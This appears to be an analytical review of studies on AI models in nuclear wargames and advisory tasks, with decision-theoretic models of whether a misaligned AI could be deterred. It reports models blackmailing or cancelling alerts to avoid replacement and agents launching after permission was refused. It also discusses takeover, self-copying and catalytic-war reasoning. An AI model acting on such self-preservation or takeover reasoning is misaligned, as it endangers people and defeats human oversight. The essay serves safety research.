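Two of the three all-out wars happened by accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, but accidents in the game escalated both to an attack on cities. GPT-5.2 therefore never chose all-out war, and its 14% in the table comes from these two accidents. Gemini chose the third all-out war, on the fourth turn of the scenario that rewarded striking first.

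Stopping just short of the highest level of escalation is not very safe when actions can go wrong. At a 10% risk per move, a player who makes ten nuclear-level moves has a 65% chance of at least one accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The models were prompted to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but none did so explicitly. Opponents treated the accidental moves as deliberate, much as Soviet officers might have misread the American bombers starting their engines in June 1980.

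### Whether the threats worked

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. The models took 268 actions at the nuclear level, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 25% of them. For tactical nuclear use or anything higher, the figure was 18% in the paper's main text and 14% in an appendix. The models also made 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and opponents de-escalated after 27% of them.

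These figures are a poor measure of deterrence. If one side threatens to retaliate against an invasion and the other stays where it is, the threat may have worked, but Payne counts it as a failure because the opponent did not step down. The figures are better evidence about compellence, forcing an opponent to stop or undo something it is already doing. Strategists have long thought compellence harder than deterrence, and Payne notes that the models mostly used nuclear weapons to compel.

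The results on credibility are also mixed. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats and often failed to act on them, while Claude made 34 and followed through more reliably. But opponents de-escalated about as often after GPT-5.2's threats (27%) as after Claude's (29%). When Claude played itself, both sides found each other credible, and the game went nuclear on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Payne calls this a "credibility trap". Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pairing played only one game, and the scenarios differed, so the difference probably has more to do with the models and the scenarios than with credibility.

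A more serious limitation is that the game hardly included mutually assured destruction. Mutual destruction occurred only if both players chose all-out war on the same turn. Otherwise, an all-out strike could win. GPT-5.2's two accidental attacks on cities both came on the final turn, so Gemini had no chance to retaliate, whereas a real state with missile submarines could have fired back. Payne's games therefore show how models behave when a first strike can win, which is the situation that a secure second-strike force is meant to prevent.

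### Advice on single decisions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models as advisers rather than as decision-makers. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision, sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, and asked eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

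For each escalation scenario, a model recommended one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Choosing at random would have produced a nuclear option 40% of the time. Nearly all of the models' nuclear recommendations were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

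The models were much less consistent than these averages suggest. When only the order of the options changed, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42% of the questions.

This inconsistency matters even if a human makes the decision. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks it the same question five times has a 67% chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. The official could then show colleagues only the answer he or she preferred. Consistency does not guarantee caution, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models and also recommended nuclear use most often.

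Whether models recommended a nuclear option depended more on the country in the scenario than on added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic strike. They recommended one in 31% of answers on behalf of North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Those added sentences raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not significantly change it for the other five models. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries bias, because some governments do threaten nuclear use earlier than others.

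The fixed list of answers may have led models to choose options they would not have proposed themselves. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. But reviewers could match most of the alternatives they gave to an option already on the list, often with conditions attached.

### An opponent that cannot retaliate

A model might hold back against a nuclear-armed opponent only to avoid retaliation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) removed the threat of retaliation. Nine models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a board game against Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expected to win, a nuclear launch would win at once, and there would be no retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics.

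Touchent varied Alpha's position in the game. Alpha was losing in one version and could win only by launching. In another, the sides were level and a launch would guarantee victory. In the third, Alpha was far ahead and would win without launching. Touchent ran each version 30 times in each of four languages. The table gives launch rates in English, then in Japanese.

| Model | Alpha losing | Sides level | Alpha winning |
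|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% / 97% | 88% / 97% | 79% / 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
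| Qwen3-Max | 100% / 93% | 100% / 87% | 100% / 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% / 93% | 83% / 93% | 100% / 87% |

Most of the models nearly always launched, even when Alpha had effectively won. The Claude models and Gemini Pro held back more often, especially in Japanese. Other languages had no consistent effect. French reduced Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to zero when Alpha was winning, but raised Gemini Pro's from 53% to 100%.

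Touchent told Sonnet which language to think in to test whether the language of the question or of the reasoning mattered. The test used the version in which Alpha was winning.

| Language of the prompt | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of the reasoning had the larger effect. Sonnet launched far less often when it reasoned in Japanese, even with the same English prompt, so a bad translation of the prompt cannot explain the difference. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons focus more on the victims, and that models absorb this in training. This explanation is plausible but untested, and no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The instruction itself also had an effect, since telling Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate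 from 40% to 93% even though the prompt was already in English.

Sonnet launched less often when it used moral language. In the 30 English runs with Alpha winning, it used words such as "civilians" or "genocide" in 13 runs and launched in one of them. It launched in 11 of the other 17. This does not prove that moral reasoning caused the restraint, since a model might reach its decision in some other way and produce reasons to match.

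### Agents that were refused permission

An AI with launch authority would also need to give it up when told to. In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o3-mini, in simulations where the agent could order a nuclear strike. In some versions the researchers withdrew the agent's freedom to act alone and refused its request for permission, but some agents launched anyway.

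The models are old, but a single confirmed case is enough to show that refusing an agent permission in words does not remove its ability to launch. In the simulation, only the agent's own compliance could prevent a strike after the refusal, whereas a missile crew that wanted to fire without permission would still lack the codes.

According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which reviews the experiment, better reasoning did not solve the problem, and no method can yet verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

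### Newer models in a war game

Several more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, played a strategy game described in *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026). In each match, two models mined resources, built forces and tried to destroy each other's base on a small map that neither could fully see. Fifteen models played 54 matches, and 46 ended with a nuclear launch. Of the 36 matches played under the later, more consistent rules, 28 ended with a launch.

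The two sides never launched on the same turn, so no match ended in mutual destruction. Ricci attributes this mainly to the rules. A launch stayed secret until the end of the turn, when it destroyed the enemy's base and ended the match, so the loser had no warning and no chance to retaliate. The scoring also removed most of the reason for caution. Mutual destruction earned zero points, the same as an ordinary defeat, so a model that was likely to lose would score no worse in a nuclear exchange.

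A threat did decide one match. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 units of uranium, enough to launch, and offered a draw. It actually had 24. GLM, which had 11, judged the threat credible and accepted. This was the only one of 14 peace offers that succeeded. The match shows that a model can respond to the prospect of a nuclear attack, at least when a draw is worth more than the likely result of fighting on. It also shows that a false claim can work when the other side cannot check it.

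### How people behave in wargames

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), by the political scientist Reid Pauly, examines records of 26 Cold War wargames played by American officials and officers. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. Most of the models in Touchent's experiment launched against such an opponent nearly every time.

The contrast is suggestive, but the games differed too much to compare directly. Pauly's players had colleagues in the room and careers to think about, and nobody had written their instructions to make a launch the winning move. Ordinary citizens are also less reluctant to use nuclear weapons than officials seem to be. Nearly a third of respondents in the survey that Slovic and Lin describe supported a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. An AI could therefore be more willing than a general to launch without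 being far from public opinion.

Payne also cautions that, although no great-power crisis has yet led to nuclear use, there have been few such crises in 80 years, and the nuclear taboo might be weaker than it looks. A proper human baseline would come from officials and officers who answered the same questions as the models, under the same rules. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting expert answers to their scenarios but have not yet done so.

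### How much depends on the test

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results.

| What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Recommend one of five actions to a real country in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Lead a country through a long crisis with no deadline | 17% of appearances reached that level |
| Lead a country through a crisis with a deadline | 100% of appearances reached that level |
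| Win a board game, in English, against an opponent that could not retaliate | 100% of runs |

The rows count different things: some count single answers, and others count whole games with many chances to escalate. No single figure can be taken as GPT-5.2's willingness to start a nuclear war. Nuclear choices were most common when the instructions or scoring rewarded winning and attached little or no penalty to a launch.

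The best objection to the alarming results is that a model told to win a game is following instructions when it makes the winning move, just as a chess program is when it sacrifices a pawn. The models may also have recognised the task as fiction. Touchent used a board game because several models, particularly Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Those refusals suggest that the models treat a serious question differently from a move in a game.

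The objection is less reassuring for a real command system. A government that gave an AI launch authority would also give it goals, written without knowing exactly which crisis it would face. If a few sentences about winning can turn a cautious model into one that always launches, the system's safety depends on how its goals are worded. Armed forces also rehearse nuclear war in realistic exercises, and a model that launched freely in games could mistake a real crisis for an exercise and launch.

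Peter Singer argues in AI Frontiers that giving an AI the launch decision is an unrealistic scenario because no political leader would give up the most important decision of their life. He cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. He is probably right about current governments, although the proposals for an American dead hand show that the idea has supporters. His argument makes tests in which models advise leaders more relevant to present policy than tests in which models make the decision. The main danger in the advisory tests is that models regularly recommend nuclear threats and change their recommendations when asked again.

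### Fear of retaliation or moral aversion

To judge whether mutually assured destruction would deter a model, it is as important to know why the model decides not to launch as how often. It might fear retaliation, object to mass killing, or simply see no need for a launch. The table shows how a model would be expected to behave if it had only one of these motives.

| Reason for restraint | Opponent can retaliate | Opponent cannot retaliate, model losing | Opponent cannot retaliate, model winning |
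|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Holds fire | Launches | Launches |
| Moral aversion | Holds fire | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| No need to launch | Holds fire unless losing | Launches | Holds fire |

Claude Opus 4.6 fits the last row in English. It never launched when Alpha was level or ahead, but launched 90% of the time when Alpha was losing. In Japanese, that rate fell to 43%, and some of its answers rejected victory through genocide, so moral aversion seems to have played a part. Haiku, the smallest Claude model, comes closest to consistent aversion. It is a little odd, though, that in English it launched more often when the sides were level (10 of 30 runs) than when launching was its only chance of winning (3 of 30). The difference could be chance, or Haiku may not have fully understood the game.

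GPT-5.2 seems more likely to be deterred by the threat of retaliation. When tested in English, it launched every time against an opponent that could not fire back, but it was the most restrained player in Payne's open-ended games against nuclear-armed opponents. The two studies also differed in their instructions, scoring and length, which could help explain the contrast. GPT-5.2's reasoning in Payne's games mentioned avoiding population centres, which suggests some moral constraint as well.

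Models can explain how fear of retaliation works. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), they assessed the war between the United States and Iran as outside observers and rated nuclear threats much more likely than nuclear use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned that using a nuclear weapon would "guarantee total destruction". But models' ability to predict that a government will be deterred doesn't show that they would be deterred themselves, since they have no cities to lose and had nothing at stake in these experiments except the result of a game.

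The experiments have also concentrated on striking first. Payne, Touchent and Ricci all gave models the chance to use nuclear weapons to win, but none asked a model to decide whether to retaliate after its own country had been destroyed and it could no longer win. A model with a strong moral aversion might refuse, but it is hard to tell from the results so far which models would.

A brief search of preprints found no experiment that varies only the certainty of retaliation. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by keeping the crisis, wording and scoring the same and telling the model that the enemy's submarines had a zero, 50% or 100% chance of surviving a first strike. A model deterred by the threat of retaliation would launch less often as that chance rose, while one with a moral aversion to launching would seldom launch at any level. The test would need more than the 30 runs per version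 that Touchent used. With 30, a fall in the launch rate from 40% to 20% could easily be chance, but with 100 it would be hard to attribute to chance.

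## What a misaligned AI would stand to lose in a nuclear war

Governments fear nuclear retaliation because it would kill their people and destroy their cities. A misaligned AI has no population to protect, but a nuclear war might destroy things it needs, such as electricity and computers. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, warn that a rogue AI would have different motivations from a human enemy and "might be impossible to deter or threaten". Whether they are right depends on the AI's goals, what it needs to achieve them, and what it expects to happen if it does nothing.

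### The condition for deterrence

Suppose an AI is deciding whether to launch a first strike. Let S be the value it places on the status quo, W the value of a successful strike, and D the value of striking and then suffering retaliation. Let r be the AI's estimate of the probability of retaliation.

A strike has two possible outcomes, so its expected value is (1 − r)W + rD. The AI gains by striking if this is more than S. Rearranging gives the condition for a strike:

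r < (W − S) / (W − D)

The right-hand side is the highest risk of retaliation that the AI would accept. The table shows this limit for four cases. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured these values for a leader or an AI.

| Who is deciding | W | S | D | Deterred once r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader who would lose the country | 100 | 60 | −1,000 | 3.6% |
| An AI that would survive the war well | 100 | 60 | 50 | 80% |
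| An AI that expects humans to replace it | 100 | −900 | −1,000 | 91% |
| An AI that retaliation would leave no worse off than now | 100 | 60 | 60 | Never |

The leader could gain 40 points by striking but could lose 1,060, so even a small chance of retaliation outweighs the gain. The AI that would survive well could also gain 40 but could lose only 10. The AI facing replacement would suffer terribly from retaliation, but it expects a future almost as bad if it does nothing, so it could gain 1,000 points and lose only 100.

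*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a closely related formula, for a nuclear standoff between states, that shows how much a first strike must gain to be worthwhile. If the chance of retaliation is 50%, the leader in the table would need to gain more than 1,060 points, but the AI that would survive well would need only a little over 10.

The formula describes an agent that weighs every outcome by its probability. An AI with a firm aversion to mass killing would not need deterring, because it would place a very low value on even a successful strike.

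If the AI is an outside actor, it would have no missiles of its own, so a "strike" would mean provoking a nuclear war between states. The war could destroy the AI's computers and power supply even if nobody knew it was responsible or tried to punish it. For this AI, r is the probability that the war destroys what it needs. The status quo also includes anything it could achieve without a war. If it could get what it wanted by trading, persuading people or quietly copying itself, S would be high and it would have little to gain from a war.

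An AI that attacked a nuclear state directly would probably face a high risk of retaliation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence, meaning an AI better than humans in every strategically important area, would struggle to disarm such a state. He expects that an attempt might leave the state with dozens of warheads, which it would probably launch. If the AI agreed with Delaney's estimate, near-certain retaliation would deter every decision-maker in the table except the last.

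### Self-preservation as an instrumental goal

An AI can have something to lose without fearing death. In a 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) imagines a robot built only to play chess. Switching it off would end its chess playing, so a sufficiently capable robot would resist. It might also break into other machines and copy itself onto them.

Self-preservation is an instrumental goal here, meaning that an agent pursues it because it helps with almost any other goal. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to share several instrumental ones, including surviving and acquiring resources. An AI that placed no value on its own existence would still have a reason to stay in operation if doing so helped it achieve its goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats survival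 as a form of power, since an agent that no longer exists has no power to pursue anything.

People could also give an AI this goal on purpose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that some might do so because they would be happy to see AI replace humanity, and others because they want a more human-like companion.

The argument implies that an AI would have a reason to avoid being caught in a nuclear war, but also a reason to start one if war seemed to be its only escape from being switched off. Self-preservation therefore lowers D when a war would destroy the AI and S when humans plan to switch it off.

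One objection to the argument is that it does not show how strong the motive would be. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on Bostrom's work, concedes that an argument of this kind shows that an AI would have an incentive but does not predict what it would do. An AI might prefer survival so slightly that almost any other consideration outweighed it. This matters because the deterrence formula depends as much on how much the AI would lose as on whether it would lose anything.

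Another objection is that the tendency may not hold for every AI. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what agents with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He finds that they would be biased towards keeping their present desires, as Bostrom expected, and towards choices that leave less to chance. A nuclear war leaves a great deal to chance, so the second bias would probably favour peace. But developers do not pick an AI's goals at random, and training could produce an AI with much stronger or weaker biases than average.

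Some goals also do not require the agent to survive. An AI that wanted to publish a document or release a piece of software would not need to survive once it had started the process, so a threat to destroy it afterwards would not deter it.

Researchers disagree about how likely such systems are. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), 40 per cent of AI researchers in a 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

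### The prospect of shutdown

How much an AI values the status quo depends on what it expects people to do to it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns a fixed reward in each period it operates, but might be permanently shut down by humans in any period. The AI can instead take a one-time penalty to seize control and then operate forever without that risk.

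Whether the AI cooperates or seizes control depends partly on its discount factor, which measures how much it values future rewards. With a factor of 0.99, each period counts 1% less than the one before. If the AI receives one unit of reward per period and has a 1% chance of being shut down each period, cooperating is worth about 50 units. Seizing control is worth 99 units minus whatever the AI loses in the attempt, so it gains by seizing control if that loss is below about 49 units.

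Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. But a nuclear war might destroy the AI and leave it with nothing. The next table adds that possibility but no other losses.

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per period | Value of cooperating | Value of a successful takeover | Highest chance of destruction the AI would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 9.2 | 9 | None |
| 0.99 | 0 | 100 | 99 | None |
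| 0.99 | 0.1% | 91 | 99 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 91 | 999 | 91% |

In this model, an AI that cares about the future may still take large risks to avoid shutdown. The most far-sighted AI in the table would accept a 91% chance of destruction because it has the most to gain by escaping shutdown. With no risk of shutdown, the AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would have no reason to fight. Cutting its risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per period lowers the chance of destruction it would accept from 49% to 8%.

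The result depends on how Saklakov defines misalignment. His misaligned AI attaches no penalty to harming people, while his aligned AI attaches an enormous one. Many real systems might fall between the two. For example, an AI could aim to please its grader rather than be honest, but still be strongly averse to killing.

Threatening an AI carries a danger similar to one between rival states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions frighten the other. Humans might fear that an AI was gaining an advantage over them, while the AI expected them to try to shut it down. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible if the AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, because humans who understood this would act first.

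This is not a reason to give up the ability to shut AI systems down, because shutting down a misaligned AI before it can do much damage avoids the problem. The risk is greatest if operators let an AI become capable of starting a war and then let it discover that they plan to replace it. They might reduce that risk by storing retired systems instead of deleting them, though this would help only if the AI believed the operators and valued being stored.

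### Power, chips and people

For an AI that expects humans to leave it running, the main question is how much it would lose in a nuclear war. Today's systems need data centres, a lot of electricity, people to maintain both, and new chips as old ones fail. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* notes that war destroys resources both sides could have used, and that data centres may be in human cities. A nuclear attack on those cities would destroy the data centres too.

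Goldstein also suggests that nuclear weapons may threaten an AI no more than other weapons do, because it might exist mainly "on the cloud". But the cloud consists of computers in buildings, and any that escaped the blast could still lose electricity. A high-altitude nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates damaging voltages in wires and electronics over a wide area.

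In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the think tank RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers whether the United States could deliberately use electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions against an AI that had spread around the world. At full strength, a pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin small components connected to it. But a windowless metal-clad building would weaken the field tenfold, and the partial protection modern electronics have against static electricity would also help. Each explosion would produce strong fields over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage the pulses would do to computers without setting one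 off.

Delaney is more confident, writing that a small number of high-altitude explosions would probably cause very widespread damage and set back AI development by years. The two researchers differ partly because Delaney is discussing one country's attack on another's AI industry, including the electricity grid that supplies it, while Vermeer asks whether the pulses could stop an AI that already has copies in many countries. Vermeer agrees that the grid is vulnerable, and even an undamaged data centre needs electricity to run.

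The electromagnetic pulse might still hurt people more than the AI. Vermeer warns that a capable AI could recover from backups or use shielded robots, while people would be left with crippled power, computing and communications systems that they needed to fight it. An AI that expected this outcome might not be deterred much by the prospect of nuclear war.

A far-sighted AI would also have to consider what would happen after its generators ran out of fuel and its chips began to fail. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would have 35% of its original chips after ten years and 12% after twenty. Making advanced chips requires specialised factories, very pure materials and machines from several countries, so a war could end production even if no data centre was hit.

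At present all of this depends on people. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by the same RAND researcher, describes a study of how an AI might cause human extinction. His team concluded that the AI would need to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical means, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and be able to carry on without human support. Even an AI that did not want to kill anyone would need that last ability to survive a nuclear war for long.

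The researchers in the same study judged that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon in the world. An AI that tried to remove humans as a threat this way would therefore wreck much of its own infrastructure without killing everyone. The researchers considered a pandemic a more plausible route to extinction, and it would leave the data centres intact. An AI's reluctance to start a nuclear war is therefore weak evidence that it is safe in other ways.

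No AI can yet run the whole chain from mines and power stations to chip factories and data centres without people, but automation could gradually end that dependence. As robots take over more of the work, an AI would lose less in a war that killed the workers, though it would still need the machines to survive the war. The next table keeps W at 100 and S at 60 and varies only how badly retaliation would hurt the AI.

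| Value after retaliation (D) | Points lost | Deterred once r exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 1,060 | 3.6% |
| −300 | 360 | 10% |
| 0 | 60 | 40% |
| 50 | 10 | 80% |
| 60 | 0 | Never |

Cutting the loss by two thirds, from 1,060 points to 360, raises the acceptable risk only to 10%. Most of the deterrent effect disappears in the final stages of automation. An AI that had automated nearly everything but still relied on people for chip-making equipment might remain fairly easy to deter. Once it could make that equipment itself, deterrence could fail quickly.

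This could happen without anyone intending it, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to automate power stations and factories. Each step would slightly improve the AI's position after a war.

### Copies and backups

An AI can also protect itself by running in many places. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that a rogue AI could copy itself to any other servers it could reach. Bostrom argues that software able to duplicate itself might care less about any particular copy than about whether some system with the same goals continued to exist. Threatening to destroy one of its computers would then do little to deter it.

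Suppose a war had a 90% chance of destroying each of an AI's sites, independently of the others. With ten sites, the chance that at least one survives is 65%, and with fifty it is 99.5%. But the sites would probably not fail independently, because they might depend on the same electricity grid or the same supplier of parts.

A surviving copy might not be able to act either. A file on a disk needs a working computer, power and somebody or something to start it. If only the file survived, the AI might not be able to pursue its goals for decades, or ever.

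Copies of an AI affect both the status quo and the outcome of a war. The table starts with an AI that expects humans to replace it.

| Where the AI has copies | S | D | Deterred once r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | −900 | −1,000 | 91% |
| On ordinary servers that its owners cannot reach, which a war would disable | 60 | −1,000 | 3.6% |
| In protected sites with their own power and spare parts | 60 | 50 | 80% |

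An AI that had escaped onto ordinary servers would no longer need a nuclear war to avoid being replaced, and it would still lose nearly everything in one. Escaping could so make it less likely to start a war, although it would be harder to control in every other respect. If it also had copies in protected sites, it would lose most of its reason to avoid a war.

### Short horizons

A loss can deter an AI only if it would come while the AI still cares about the outcome. If an AI's goal covered only the time before the enemy's missiles could arrive, retaliation would leave the AI no worse off, so the threat of retaliation would not deter it. GPT-5.2 was in a similar position when it used a tactical nuclear weapon on the last turn of one of Payne's crisis games, because its opponent had no turn left to respond.

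Slower harms would deter fewer AI systems than immediate ones. An AI that cared half as much about each year as about the year before would give a year a decade away about a thousandth of the weight of the present one. It would care very little about running out of chips a decade after a war, but it would still care about losing power the same week.

A short horizon also removes most of an AI's reasons to start a war. An AI without launch authority would have to plan and wait for results, and it would have little reason to do either if it cared only about the next few minutes. In the table based on Saklakov's model, the AI with the shortest horizon gained nothing even from a takeover that was certain to succeed. A short horizon is more dangerous in an AI that already has launch authority, because that AI could start a war with a single decision.

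An AI with a modest goal may still plan far ahead. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, as long as nothing else served its goal better. It would therefore have a reason to protect its computers from a war.

### What present models seem to pursue

These arguments are mostly about hypothetical systems. Experiments offer some evidence about the goals of real ones, although none of the experiments below involved a model weighing the damage from a nuclear war.

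*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes tests of 16 models from several companies, which Anthropic published in June 2025. Each model worked as an email agent at a fictional company. In one scenario, it learned that an executive called Kyle planned to wipe it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Five leading models tried to blackmail him in 79% to 96% of runs. In a more extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room with little oxygen, and the models could cancel the emergency alert, which they did about 60% of the time on average.

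In control runs without the threat of replacement, none of the models resorted to blackmail. The tests therefore suggest that some models treated replacement as worth doing serious harm to prevent, as the AI in the third case does. But the researchers had deliberately closed off gentler options. Some versions included emails showing that other employees had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. The tests also did not vary the punishment for blackmail, so they cannot show whether a threat of punishment would have deterred the models.

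Whether the models were protecting themselves for instrumental reasons is less clear. Rates of misconduct stayed high even when the replacement had the same goals and could have carried on the work. Claude Opus 4 reasoned that it could not verify the claim about the new system's goals, which fits Bostrom's argument, but a model's written explanation may not reveal the real cause of its choice. The models may also have been reproducing how characters in stories behave when threatened.

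Models sometimes acted against their company because of a conflict over goals, even without any threat to them. In a separate scenario, the company's new direction conflicted with the model's assigned mission, and a competitor asked for confidential plans. The researchers told the model that it would not be replaced for refusing. All 16 models leaked the plans at least some of the time, with rates from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or 100% for several others. Promising not to shut an AI down would therefore not remove every motive for harming people.

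Some of the models may have recognised the tests as fiction. When Anthropic asked them to consider whether the situation was real, they behaved worse in the runs where they said it was real. Salib takes this as a sign that they might misbehave more in real use, though a model that says a scenario is real may still act differently outside a test.

The models are more than a year old, and newer ones might behave differently. Developers could also train a model to accept replacement in tests like these, but it might still resist in a situation unlike its training.

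Training can also teach models to pursue high scores, and some have learned to exploit flaws in tests to score well without doing what the designers intended. An AI that cared only about its score on the current task would have no general wish for a war, but if launching a weapon earned a high score, retaliation after the grading would not deter it. Only its training, or controls on what it could access, could restrain it. But a model that exploits flawed tests could instead want high scores for years to come, and it would then need its graders and the computers that record the scores to survive.

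### How long self-interest would protect people

Suppose a future AI has long-term goals, depends on a working industrial economy, and does not expect humans to shut it down. It would have good reasons to avoid nuclear war even if it cared nothing for human life. A war could destroy its computers and the people who maintain them, whether or not anyone chose to punish the AI. The AI might even try to prevent a war that humans were about to start by mistake.

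*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, Existential Risk Observatory's reply to the RAND study, argues that an AI that had escaped human control would have no need to hurry, because it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. Such an AI would be foolish to risk a nuclear war while it still needed power stations and chip factories that it could not rebuild. This reasoning depends on the AI's freedom being secure. If the AI feared that people would regain control or that a rival AI would overtake it, waiting would be risky.

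A patient AI could also use the time to make itself independent of people, and the protection would then end. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people while that produced the most digits, then turn on them once destroying them would produce more. He warns against relying on instrumental reasons to keep such an AI safe, because those reasons change with its situation. An AI that regarded mass killing as wrong would not become more dangerous just because chips could be made without people.

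Observers might see no sign of the change, because until it became independent, an AI that avoided war out of self-interest would behave much like one that avoided it on principle. The two could also behave differently earlier, if people threatened to replace the AI while it still depended on them. If the self-interested AI was both independent and under threat, with S at −900 and D at 50, it would be better off after a nuclear war than under the status quo, and no probability of retaliation would deter it.

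Saklakov cites results suggesting that checking an AI's incentives may be computationally intractable in general. An AI's dependence on people is easier to observe. Governments could find out which power stations, chip factories and data centres would keep running if nobody came to work, and for how long. They could also require that some essential steps continue to need human labour, although companies would object to the cost and a rival country might not follow the rule. This requirement would preserve an AI's reason to avoid a nuclear war only if the AI looked far enough ahead to care about losing that labour.

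## Whether retaliation could be aimed at an AI

Retaliation deters an attacker only if the victim can aim it at that attacker. Cold War planners could assume that an attack would come from a state with a capital and cities, that submarines would survive to retaliate, and that the attacker's leaders would know this beforehand. Each of these assumptions would be less reliable if the attacker were an AI acting for itself.

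### Knowing who struck

Satellites and radars can usually show where a missile came from, but an AI with no missiles of its own would leave no launch to detect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure may be hard to trace, which could tempt attackers who expect to escape blame.

If investigators traced an attack to an AI, they would still have to find out whether it had followed a government's orders, been misused by a criminal, or acted for itself. A government that had ordered the attack would have good reason to claim that its AI had escaped its control, and a government whose AI really had escaped would struggle to convince anyone. If other states accepted the excuse, governments could attack through their AI systems without punishment, but if they rejected it, an AI could provoke retaliation against a country whose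 leaders had not wanted war.

States could agree to hold each government responsible for any AI on its territory. This would give governments a strong reason to control their systems, but it would not deter an AI that did not care what happened to its host country.

### Catalytic war

A catalytic war is one that a third party starts between two others while staying hidden or unpunished. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction and comes out unchanged, as James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy, explains in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. During the Cold War, the main fear about catalytic war was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. This never happened, and many people thought it unworkable. Johnson (2021) argues in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age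 of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that digital technology has made it more plausible.

An AI without launch authority could in principle benefit from such a war, because the retaliation would fall on the states that owned the weapons. If two states each blamed the other, neither would look for a third culprit. Governments that might have worked together to shut the AI down would be fighting each other instead, and the survivors would have more urgent problems than dealing with the AI.

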